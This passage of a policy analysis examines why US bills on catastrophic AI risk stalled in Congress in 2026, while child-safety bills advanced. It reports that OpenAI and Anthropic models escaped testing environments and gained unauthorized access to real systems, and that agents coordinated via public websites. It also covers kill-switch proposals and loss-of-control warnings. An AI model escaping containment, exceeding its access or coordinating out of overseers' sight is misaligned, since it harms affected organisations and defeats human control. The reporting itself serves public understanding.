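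| KIDS Act | Guthrie (R), after a compromise with Pallone (D) | Platform policies against harms to minors; chatbots must disclose that they are AI | House committee: 28–24. House: 267–117 | Not law; passed the House |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Blackburn (R), Blumenthal (D) | Duty of care toward minors | Senate Commerce: voice vote | Not law; approved in committee |
| CHATBOT Act | Cruz (R), Schatz (D) | Parental consent and oversight for minors' chatbot accounts | Senate Commerce: voice vote | Not law; approved in committee |
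| Youth AI Privacy Act | Markey (D) | No advertising to minors in chatbots; limits on what chatbots remember | Senate Commerce: voice vote | Not law; approved in committee |
| Children's AI Toy Safety Act | Duckworth (D), Murkowski (R) | Federal study and action plan on AI toys | Senate Commerce: voice vote | Not law; approved in committee |
| SCREEN Act | Lee (R) | Age checks on pornography sites | Senate Commerce: 15–13 | Not law; needed a second committee vote because too few members attended in person |

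### Was child safety Cruz's real reason?

Cruz had promised to act on child safety well before he cancelled the AI markup, so he did not invent the priority to avoid a vote on AI. On May 12 he told parents rallying at the Capitol that his committee would advance KOSA and other bills. "If we do nothing else in Washington, we need to be protecting our kids," he said, according to The Washington Times (2026). *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that parents who had lost children to online harms wrote to him and Maria Cantwell in July to ask for a KOSA markup.

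Child safety may not fully explain the delay. Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the final countdown* attributed it to unfinished negotiations over mandatory safety testing, government oversight and risk mitigation. Both explanations can be true, but the unfinished negotiations would have been enough to cause the delay, since the negotiators had not agreed on a text.

S. 2938 is the exception. Its text had been public for ten months, and Cruz could have added it to the August agenda. He didn't, which is better evidence of his view of the bill than of the time the children's bills took up.

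The two subjects were also less separate than the cancellation suggests. According to the insurance trade association NAMIC (2026), Cruz said on July 21 that he intended to mark up Blackburn's children's bill if she introduced it with narrow preemption of state AI laws. At that point he seems to have seen child safety as a possible way to pass the AI legislation he wanted.

### Why the children's bills drew more support

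Supporters of the children's bills could point to particular victims. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that parents at the August markup held up pictures of their dead children, and that Cantwell spoke of young people in her state who had died of fentanyl poisoning after buying pills from dealers on Snapchat. Supporters of the catastrophic-risk bills mostly had to describe deaths that had not happened. The OpenAI escape in July gave them a real incident, but its known victims were technology companies such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

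Court cases added to the pressure. Families sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a maker of AI companions, after teenagers killed themselves, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several such suits, according to Legis1. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general that it had harmed children, without admitting wrongdoing (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lawsuits like these can reveal internal documents and give companies a reason to prefer a clear federal rule, but people cannot bring them over a catastrophe that has not occurred.

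Support in Congress differed enormously:

- **Cosponsors.** KOSA had 75 in the Senate, more than enough to end a filibuster if they all voted that way. S. 2938 had one on the Commerce Committee.
- **Hearings.** Three parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots testified to a Judiciary subcommittee before Durbin and Hawley had even introduced the AI LEAD Act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. S. 2938 never got a hearing.
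- **Markups.** The Commerce Committee approved four children's bills in one meeting. None of the four introduced catastrophic-risk bills got a markup in any committee.

Some of the children's bills would also do less. The toy bill would mainly require a study. As introduced, the Youth AI Privacy Act would have required the Federal Trade Commission to limit how long chatbots could use a minor's personal data. The committee replaced that power with a 30-day default that parents could extend, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). By contrast, FRONTIER would let a new Under Secretary set many of its most important requirements, and S. 2938 would let the Energy Department demand a company's model weights.

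The children's bills had a harder time on speech and privacy. Civil liberties groups argued that they would restrict lawful speech and push platforms to collect identity documents from everyone. *The House Passed The KIDS Act* (McKinney, 2026) described the House package as an attempt to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon raises fewer of these problems. A trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon also opposed KOSA, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, but the committee approved all three.

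### Why the Take It Down Act became law

The Take It Down Act is the best comparison because Cruz and Klobuchar, who wrote it, later negotiated the Senate's draft on catastrophic risk. They were willing to regulate technology companies together, and Cruz had the same power over the committee's agenda in both cases, so neither factor explains why the outcomes differed.

The law was much narrower than the catastrophic-risk draft. Everyone involved could agree on what an intimate image is and that publishing one without consent is wrong. The law punishes the person who publishes the image and gives platforms one main duty, but it does not regulate the companies that build AI models. The catastrophic-risk draft required agreement on which models were dangerous, who would test them and what an official could do about the results.

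The law also placed little burden on companies. Large platforms already had systems for removing prohibited content, and they had a year to prepare for the new removal deadline. Meta, Google and Snap endorsed the bill. Compulsory testing would have been a much greater burden because it could have delayed a company's most valuable product.

Melania Trump campaigned for the Take It Down Act, and in his March 2025 address the President asked Congress to pass it. He gave none of the catastrophic-risk bills that kind of help. But his administration's support for child safety had limits. In July 2026 it brokered a deal that let Meta and Google send lower-level executives, instead of their chief executives, to a Senate hearing on the subject. In return, the administration backed a bill on sentences for sextortion, Lau and colleagues reported. Like much of the Take It Down Act, that bill targeted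 individual criminals.

Preemption of state law explains less of why the Take It Down Act passed while the catastrophic-risk bills stalled. The Act does not expressly override state laws, so it did not threaten the protections most states already had against nonconsensual intimate images. Three of the four catastrophic-risk bills introduced also left state laws alone.

KOSA had sympathetic victims and far more Senate cosponsors than it needed, but in two successive Congresses the House rejected the broad duty it would have imposed on platforms. The Take It Down Act therefore probably succeeded more because of its light burden on platforms and White House support than because of its subject. Even a closely related subject did not guarantee Cruz's help. On September 30, 2026, he blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow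 Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### Did the children's bills use up the time?

Committees have limited time, and so do the few aides who understand AI. Blackburn and Blumenthal, two of the three senators known to have backed S. 2938, were also leading KOSA. They might have pushed harder for S. 2938 without another bill closer to passing. Child safety probably took some attention from catastrophic risk, though the public record contains almost no evidence of it.

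The cancelled markup is a poor example of child safety taking the place of catastrophic risk. Cruz postponed the meeting by only a few weeks, and the Senate talks stalled in late September, long after the children's markup. If child safety had been the main obstacle, the draft should have advanced after that markup.

The timing in the House does not support this explanation either. The House passed the KIDS Act more than three weeks before members introduced FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act. Negotiating that bill may have left Energy and Commerce staff less time for FRONTIER's June draft, but the Kill Switch and whistleblower bills were before committees that had no part in either children's package.

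In 2025, AI policy seems to have displaced child safety, rather than the other way around. *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (Axios, July 2025) reported that Blackburn's break with Cruz over the moratorium on state AI laws had hurt KOSA. An AI lobbyist told Axios that the break had "frozen whatever momentum was left". Children and Screens' *Policy Update August 2025* (2025) likewise found that AI policy and the budget had often taken precedence over children's online safety that year. KOSA did not get a markup until August 2026, almost 15 months after its sponsors introduced it.

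Most children's bills also failed, which further weakens the claim that child safety displaced catastrophic risk. If Congress had set catastrophic risk aside to work on child safety, some of the time it saved should have produced new laws. Instead, the two chambers passed or advanced incompatible children's bills. Hawley, a Republican, sponsored two bills on different subjects in the same week of September 2025, and neither became law.

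California acted on both child safety and catastrophic risk. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, and a day later he signed 13 on children's online safety (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). One-party control made this easier, but the two subjects need not compete.

### Did child safety build a coalition?

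Some evidence supports a more hopeful reading, that members of both parties learned to regulate AI together by working on the children's bills. Cruz and Klobuchar had worked together before they wrote their catastrophic-risk draft. The draft included a duty of care, the same legal idea that Blackburn and Blumenthal had spent years defending in KOSA. The two causes also shared some outside supporters. Encode AI, for example, welcomed FRONTIER's narrower preemption clause and endorsed the AI LEAD Act.

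Child safety probably explains little of this, given the order of events. Hawley and Blumenthal's licensing plan and the forerunner of the Senate draft both date from 2023, before the GUARD Act or the Take It Down Act existed. Duties of care are also much older than KOSA. Members already inclined to regulate technology companies may simply have worked on several problems at once.

KOSA's larger coalition did not carry over to S. 2938 either. According to Cruz, many of KOSA's cosponsors sat on the Commerce Committee. Blackburn was the only committee member who also signed S. 2938.

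## Why did the alarm of September 2026 not lead to a vote?

Grieving parents campaigned at the Capitol for the children's bills. The catastrophic-risk bills had no comparable public pressure behind them until September 2026, when employees of leading AI companies said openly that their industry's work might kill everyone. Members of both parties then called for new rules. Senators tried twice that month to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, and each time one Republican objected. Leaders did not schedule a vote on any other AI safety bill. Little time was left before the election, but leaders had a lot of control over how Congress used it.

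### The warnings

In July, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). On August 10, a group of 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui asked the companies' chief executives to explain what had happened and called for congressional hearings (Reuters, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). House Democrats also asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings in a letter published by Casar's office, writing that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI development.

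On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses human abilities. According to TechSpot (2026), Coxon said many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had grasped it but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

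Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan to keep superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board on September 9. He wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence unless researchers found more reliable ways to make it do what they intend.

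Insiders had spoken out before, including in a collective effort in July by more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, among them Anthropic co-founders (Fortune, 2026). But Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and it came just after two companies had admitted losing control of models during tests. Hubinger's reply is hard to read as marketing, since few investors would be reassured to hear that the company had no plan for controlling its most important future product. Some people nevertheless dismissed it as marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

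### What lawmakers did

Congress was away when Coxon posted. Rozen reported for Reuters that by September 10, lawmakers who rarely took part in AI debates were calling for rules. Most were Democrats, including Patty Murray, the party's senior member on the Senate Appropriations Committee, and two possible presidential candidates, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. The smaller group of Republicans included Ted Cruz, who mentioned the bill he was negotiating when he appeared on the television program "The View". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked Johnson to convene a "special session on AI".

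Some members used their investigative powers. On September 9, Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the July escape, with answers due by October 1, and called the company's conduct "reckless", LaCasse reported. Richard Blumenthal wrote separately to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about reports that the company's agents had used public websites to communicate and coordinate with each other.

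Company leaders added to the pressure. OpenAI said on September 9 that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, according to Gold. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development on September 12, that Altman agreed the same day, and that Elon Musk added his support. By September 14, Johnson had rejected a moratorium and President Trump had called the danger a hoax.

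The next day, Axios published a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, S. 2938. "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer," they wrote. They needed the majority leader, John Thune, to agree. He could have brought the bill to the floor without waiting for Cruz's committee, but it would have needed 60 votes if anyone objected. Thune was also negotiating his own bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, and S. 2938 did not get a vote.

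Other members responded to the alarm by writing new proposals:

- Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development.
- Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, published a five-step plan that included certification of new models and a new federal agency.
- John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote a bill to require a kill switch.
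- Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed an AI Safety Board.
- Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont, both Democrats, announced a bill for a regulator that could pause some releases for up to six months, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).
- Hawley announced a further bill, on AI companies' liability.

The alarm led to more proposals, but none gained a majority. S. 2938 and FRONTIER already had finished texts and sponsors from both parties, so a senator who wanted quick action could have cosponsored either bill or pressed for a vote on it. Several of the new proposals were stricter than either bill and had little chance of winning Republican votes.

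Some members openly doubted that Congress would act. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said, according to ABC News. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress had not even passed a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

### Kennedy's emergency button

Kennedy thought his AI Emergency Button Act was the only AI safety bill that could pass soon. He told Everett and Gold that he was unsure whether anyone would object. On the evening of September 16, he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent.

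The bill would have required any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a way to shut it down, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The company, not the government, would decide when to shut the model down. Kennedy's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said that in the worst case, a model could operate beyond effective human control.

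Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He gave three main reasons:

- Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements on it.
- An open-ended mandate could reach systems used throughout the economy, such as search engines and medical software. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis".
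- Acting in haste could kill innovation, a point reported in Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026).

Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, arguing that another congressional study could delay action. Paul defended his objection the next day, telling reporters that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry first.

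Paul's worry about breadth was reasonable, but the problem could be fixed. As Kennedy described it, the duty would fall on companies that sell advanced models, not on doctors who use them. A clear threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in S. 2938, would have excluded most medical software. But some medical products run on frontier models and would stop working if the developer pressed the button.

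He also had a fair complaint about procedure. The day before, Stanciuc had reported that Kennedy still planned to introduce the bill that Wednesday, so no committee had examined it. But Congress had already studied AI in general. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, brought lawmakers and technology executives together in 2023, and a bipartisan working group published its recommendations in 2024. Paul chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, so he could have held hearings on the July escapes himself.

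Even if Paul had stayed silent, the bill would still have had to pass the House, whose Speaker did not want to act on AI before the election. It also would have changed less than its name suggests. A shutdown button doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed a problem, and the bill left the decision to a company that could lose money by shutting down its product. The bill's mildness was probably its main appeal, so its failure was a bad sign for stricter bills.

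Paul's objection alone does not show how many senators opposed the bill. Kennedy thought resistance was widespread, telling Fox News there was "no appetite in my caucus" for acting on AI. If he was right, Paul spared his Republican colleagues a vote on a kill switch a week after a warning of human extinction had reached 100 million people.

Warner made the second attempt on September 29, and Cruz blocked it. Warner's bill would have given a federal board early access to new models and required developers to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible, according to Roll Call, but it did not yet have a bill number. Cruz said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". His complaint about haste resembled Paul's, but Cruz was also working on a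 competing bill, so he had a reason to block Warner's even if he wanted a law.

The table shows the main requests for action in September.

| Request | Who asked | Who had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote on S. 2938 | Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D), by letter | Thune, then 60 senators if anyone objected | No vote |
| A special session, or a delay to the House recess | Luna (R); some House Democrats | Johnson | The recess went ahead |
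| Passage of the AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R), September 16 | Every senator | Paul (R) objected |
| Passage of the AI Safety Board bill | Warner (D), September 29 | Every senator | Cruz (R) objected |

### Was there too little time?

Congress was short of time. As of July 21, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year. The House returned in the week of September 14, then left for a six-week recess that ended after the November 3 election. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, cited the tight schedule when he said he did not expect an AI solution to reach a vote.

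The Senate also could not pass a contested bill quickly. Two rounds of cloture could take up to 60 hours, nearly three-quarters of the Senate's time in session in an average month through August. Thune would have had to give up much of his remaining agenda for a bill that the House would not take up before November.

But leaders had made many of the decisions that used up the time. S. 2938 had been public for almost a year by September, and a hearing in the spring would have used no floor time. Johnson could have shortened the recess. Thune could have kept the Senate in session through nights and weekends, which would have fit 60 hours of debate into two and a half days.

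Congress has moved faster in other emergencies. ABC News noted that Congress worked with the White House to support the economy in 2008 and 2020. But both presidents wanted the legislation, and the damage was already visible. Regulating a new technology also requires more agreement on details than sending out money. Solender cited three major bipartisan laws that followed the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and Congress passed each at least ten months after the attack.

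The three weeks between Coxon's post and the collapse of the Senate talks were therefore too short to write a good law from scratch, but long enough to vote on a finished bill. S. 2938 and FRONTIER had complete texts, and leaders chose not to bring them up. Lack of time is most plausible as a cause for the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, because the negotiators still disagreed about testing and might have settled that with another month. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while", according to Rozen.

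Thune did not sound opposed to a law. On September 15 he told reporters that Congress could "put guardrails around" the gravest threats without the United States losing its lead, according to Deseret News' *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). But he apparently did not think a law urgent enough to clear the schedule for it.

### Did Democrats wait for their majority?

Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and will control the agenda from January 2027. A Democrat who disliked Cruz's demand to override state laws could refuse it in November 2026 and expect a better starting point two months later.

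In a recent precedent, several AI bills that had cleared committee died in the winter after the 2024 election. Axios (2024) reported that Republicans had little incentive to make deals on AI after the election because they could wait until they had control.

Some Democrats were thinking this way before the 2026 election. In June, *White House's Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate*, reposted by Simple News Channel, described Democrats as wary of legislating on AI under Republican control. Some saw a House majority as their best chance to pass rules closer to their priorities. Lori Trahan had broken with her party's House leadership by working on a bipartisan bill.

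Waiting has drawbacks, though. Trump will still be able to veto bills in 2027, and most Senate bills will still need 60 votes, so a Democratic majority could more easily change which bills reach the floor than which become law. Delay also pushes back when new duties would take effect. Republicans had a reason to offer more while they still controlled the agenda. According to an analysis reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, they might make concessions in 2026 that they would not consider in the minority.

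Many Democrats tried to act before the election. Klobuchar kept negotiating, Warner asked for immediate passage, and in August Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act that year, according to his office's website. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who was in line to become the second-ranking Senate Democrat, said the Senate should return early if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session. Democrats also did not control the schedule in September, and Republicans blocked both requests for unanimous consent, so a Democratic strategy of waiting can't explain why there was no vote that month.

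It is a better explanation for November. Trahan's revision of FRONTIER, the Senate Democrats' debate about how to regulate AI in the new Congress and John Hickenlooper's letter about a select committee all suggest that the party was preparing for January. But no Democrat is known to have turned down a finished agreement to wait, and no such agreement seems to have existed.

The lame-duck session was also going badly for the Republicans who ran it. Absences had disrupted the House schedule, and at the end of November Congress still had to finish the defense bill and fund the government.

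By early December, leaders had agreed to include three chip export controls in the defense bill, where the measures would not need their own floor time. They are not known to have agreed to include any of the catastrophic-risk bills. Cruz had said in September that a markup of the Senate draft would have to wait for the lame-duck session, but none had taken place by December 5.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, the latest bipartisan text, released it as a discussion draft on December 2, a month before the Congress was due to end. Two days later, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) covered the incoming majority's plans.

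## Was the bipartisan interest substantive or symbolic?

By December 2026, members of both parties had introduced bills on catastrophic AI risk, written letters about it and warned of it on television. Some may have wanted a law and failed to get one. Others may have wanted to show voters they cared, and a bill that dies in committee can do that nearly as well as one that passes.

A member's interest is substantive here if they will give up something valuable, such as staff time, a favorite clause or the goodwill of party leaders, to get a law passed. It is symbolic if announcing the bill gives them most of what they wanted. Many members fall in between. The bills' failure is weak evidence that interest was symbolic, because most sincere bills also fail. Sacrifices that bring a sponsor little publicity are better evidence of whether their interest is substantive.

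### Why introducing a bill is cheap

The political scientist David Mayhew gave the classic account of symbolic lawmaking in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). He assumed that members of Congress care above all about reelection and asked which activities help them win it. One is claiming credit for a visible benefit, such as a new bridge. Another is position-taking, which means making a public statement or introducing a bill to win credit with voters, whether or not a law results. If voters reward the position itself, a member has no electoral reason to do the slow work of passing a bill.

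Catastrophic risk is well suited to position-taking because nobody can see a catastrophe that a law prevented. Josh Hawley could get credit for S. 2938 as soon as he introduced it, but if federal testing under the bill stopped an AI-assisted attack in 2029, he could hardly claim credit for that with voters.

Introducing a bill also takes its sponsor very little effort. Lawyers employed by Congress draft the text on request, and no rule limits how many bills a member can introduce. The 17,500 bills of the 119th Congress come to about 33 per member. By mid-September 2026, dozens of them were about AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Three months earlier, *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) described Democrats proposing more and more AI rules under pressure from worried voters, as Mayhew's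 theory would predict in an election year.

Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman's *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014) tracked each member's bills through five stages, from introduction to enactment, and gave important bills more weight than ceremonial ones. Committee chairs, senior members and members of the majority party got their bills further than others did. The most effective members also tended to work on subjects they knew from earlier careers and to compromise with people who were not their natural allies. *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023), which they wrote with Laurel Harbridge-Yong, found that members who attracted more cosponsors from the other party had more success, even when their own party was in the majority.

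Given these findings, Ted Lieu had little chance of passing the AI Kill Switch Act, however much he wanted to, because he was in the minority and chaired no committee. But he has a degree in computer science, and Jay Obernolte has a master's in artificial intelligence. Both chose a subject they understood, which is some evidence that they cared about the result.

### Signs of serious effort

A detailed bill text is weak evidence of its sponsors' sincerity, since outside groups will often help write one. Cosponsors from both parties are better evidence because they take more work to find, and those on the committee responsible for the bill are the most useful.

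Seeking a hearing is a moderately good sign of substantive interest, because it exposes the bill to hostile questions and creates a public record that supporters can use later. A sponsor who never asks for one has probably not thought hard about how to persuade colleagues. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) partly blames the failure of earlier AI bills on Chuck Schumer's nine private forums in 2023, which left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals. Those bills also had other problems.

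Concessions are stronger evidence of substantive interest, because a compromise makes a sponsor's message less clear and annoys allies. Attaching a provision to a must-pass bill may be the strongest evidence, because the provision becomes a small part of a text of more than a thousand pages and the sponsor loses most of the publicity. Defying party leaders can also hurt a sponsor politically, although some voters admire it.

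The table applies these signs to the five main proposals. It leaves out the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors published too late for a fair comparison.

| Sign | S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Senate draft (Cruz, Klobuchar, Thune) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed text | Public since September 2025 | Public since July 2026, after a June draft | Public since July 2026 | Ready in mid-September 2026 | None published |
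| Sponsors from both parties | Two Republicans, one Democrat | Three from each party | One from each party at introduction | No Democrat known | Two Republicans, one Democrat |
| Support on the responsible committee | Blackburn, one of 28 members | Obernolte, Trahan and Peters | None known | Kennedy tried to bypass committee | Cruz, the chair |
| Push for a hearing, markup or vote | Letter asking leaders for a vote | No markup | Lieu called for passage in 2026 | Request for unanimous consent | Cruz cancelled a July markup on AI |
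| Concessions | None public | Narrower preemption of state laws | None public | Rejected Paul's offer of a study committee | Months of bargaining over testing |
| Attempt on a must-pass bill | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Defiance of party leaders | Hawley argued for mandatory testing after Trump's "hoax" posts | Trahan broke with House Democratic leaders | None known beyond Moran's sponsorship | Kennedy acted despite "no appetite" among Republicans | Cruz kept negotiating after the "hoax" posts |

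Among the introduced bills, FRONTIER has the strongest evidence that its sponsors' interest was substantive. They published a draft, drew criticism from Lori Trahan's own party within hours, and gave up part of what Republicans wanted from preemption. They also kept promoting the bill after the July press release, which would have been enough if they had wanted only credit. Solender reported that they were still promoting it in mid-September, when Speaker Mike Johnson was signaling that the House would not act.

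Hawley's record is mixed. He contradicted the President in public on a question that Trump had made personal, and he kept raising it for a year. But he and Richard Blumenthal recruited only one cosponsor in 14 months. They also published no revision of their bill, which had some obvious gaps, such as the lack of security rules for the model weights it would collect. Perhaps they had nobody to bargain with, since Ted Cruz was unwilling to hold a hearing. Hawley was also leading bills on chatbots and AI liability, so he may have been dividing his effort among too many bills.

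John Kennedy's bill looks the most like position-taking. Asking for unanimous consent takes a few minutes and puts the blame for failure on whoever objects. Still, Kennedy said beforehand that he was unsure whether anyone would object, and the bill was mild enough that he might have succeeded.

The Senate draft is the hardest to judge because its authors published nothing that would have brought them credit or let anyone check their commitment. Senators who only want to look active rarely spend months on a text that nobody can read. They might do so to keep other bills off the agenda, but Cruz and John Thune could block those bills without writing their own.

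Timing also helps distinguish substantive interest from symbolic interest among the sponsors. Mayhew's theory predicts that many members will take up an issue when the public starts to notice it. Kennedy, Mark Warner and others wrote their bills around the time of the September alarm. Hawley and Blumenthal had been working on AI licensing since 2023, and Obernolte and Trahan published their draft before OpenAI's models escaped in July.

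### What Congress put into the 2025 defense act

Congress did pass some provisions on advanced AI, nearly all of them in the defense authorization for fiscal 2026. Most federal AI legislation enacted since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 has passed as part of the annual defense bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA comes closest to the subject of the stalled bills. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up, by April 1, 2026, an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for evaluating and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study rivals' progress and consider how people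 could override such systems. It must meet at least every three months and report by January 31, 2027, and its authority ends in December 2027, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had proposed such a committee in a separate bill in July 2025. The bill's text on congress.wiki has the same reporting and expiry dates as the final act, and the idea became law about five months after he proposed it. An earlier version of the defense bill defined artificial general intelligence as systems that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Kraus noted that the final act uses the term without defining it.

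Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes several related sections:

- Section 1533 sets up a team to write a common framework for assessing the AI that the Defense Department builds or buys.
- Section 1512 requires a security policy for the department's AI that covers threats such as data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.
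- Section 1513 requires security standards for the AI that the department buys.
- Section 6601 has the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments.
- Section 6603 calls for standards for testing AI used by the intelligence agencies.

These sections are not position-taking in Mayhew's sense, since hardly any voter has heard of them. Some people also had to work to get them passed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it had helped section 1533 survive the final negotiations. The group has reason to exaggerate its victories, but its claim suggests that somebody wanted the section removed.

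Four weeks before the committee was due to exist, Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored two of the chip-control measures, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to stress the importance of section 1535 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Checking whether an agency has obeyed a law is unglamorous work and a fair sign that a member cares about the result. Banks wrote mainly about competition with China, though, as he said in his first sentence.

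The sections were also much easier to pass than S. 2938 or FRONTIER, because their duties fall almost entirely on the government. The steering committee can't make a company test a model, report an escape or delay a release. Section 1513 is the main exception, because its standards will become requirements in the relevant Pentagon contracts, which several frontier developers want, but a company could avoid the standards by not selling to the Pentagon.

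The sections' effect will depend on officials who may not share the drafters' caution. Kraus pointed to a statement in a Pentagon strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth also created a board to remove barriers to faster adoption. Under that strategy, officials could use the assessment framework in section 1533 to check performance more than safety. The full assessment of major systems is not due until 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

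These sections are stronger evidence that Congress will plan for very advanced AI when planning costs companies little than that it used planning as an easy substitute for regulation. A substitute should reduce the pressure to regulate, and no congressional leader seems to have cited the steering committee as a reason to wait. Johnson cited the AI companies' voluntary commitment instead. The committee's report was also due four weeks after the 119th Congress ended, too late to affect any of the stalled bills.

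### The antitrust exemption

A less familiar proposal came closer to addressing the central problem of September 2026, which was that companies said they were racing because their rivals were. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. If two AI companies agreed to hold back a dangerous model for six months, a customer or a smaller rival might sue them.

Banks and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) on July 23, 2026, the same day that House members introduced FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act. The bill would create an exemption for two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and assistance about defined security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first sent the Justice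 Department a written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

The covered risks include help with biological and other weapons, the loss of human ability to monitor or shut down a system, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such outcomes likely. A company would have to give notice but would not need approval. If sued, it would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that commercial motives played at most an insubstantial part. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, for instance on the grounds that the agreement would probably increase the overall risk.

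That test is hard to meet because a company that is behind on its next model has an obvious commercial reason to want everyone to pause, and its rivals' lawyers would look for emails that mentioned that motive. The exemption would probably make a joint pause possible, but not safe enough for the companies' lawyers to recommend.

The sponsors barely mentioned pauses in public. Their announcement, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat* (2026), focused on Chinese espionage and "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more advanced one. They also said that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing and dividing up markets. The text lists those practices, but only as limits on sharing information, not on agreements to delay. The main protection against abuse of those agreements is the test of purpose.

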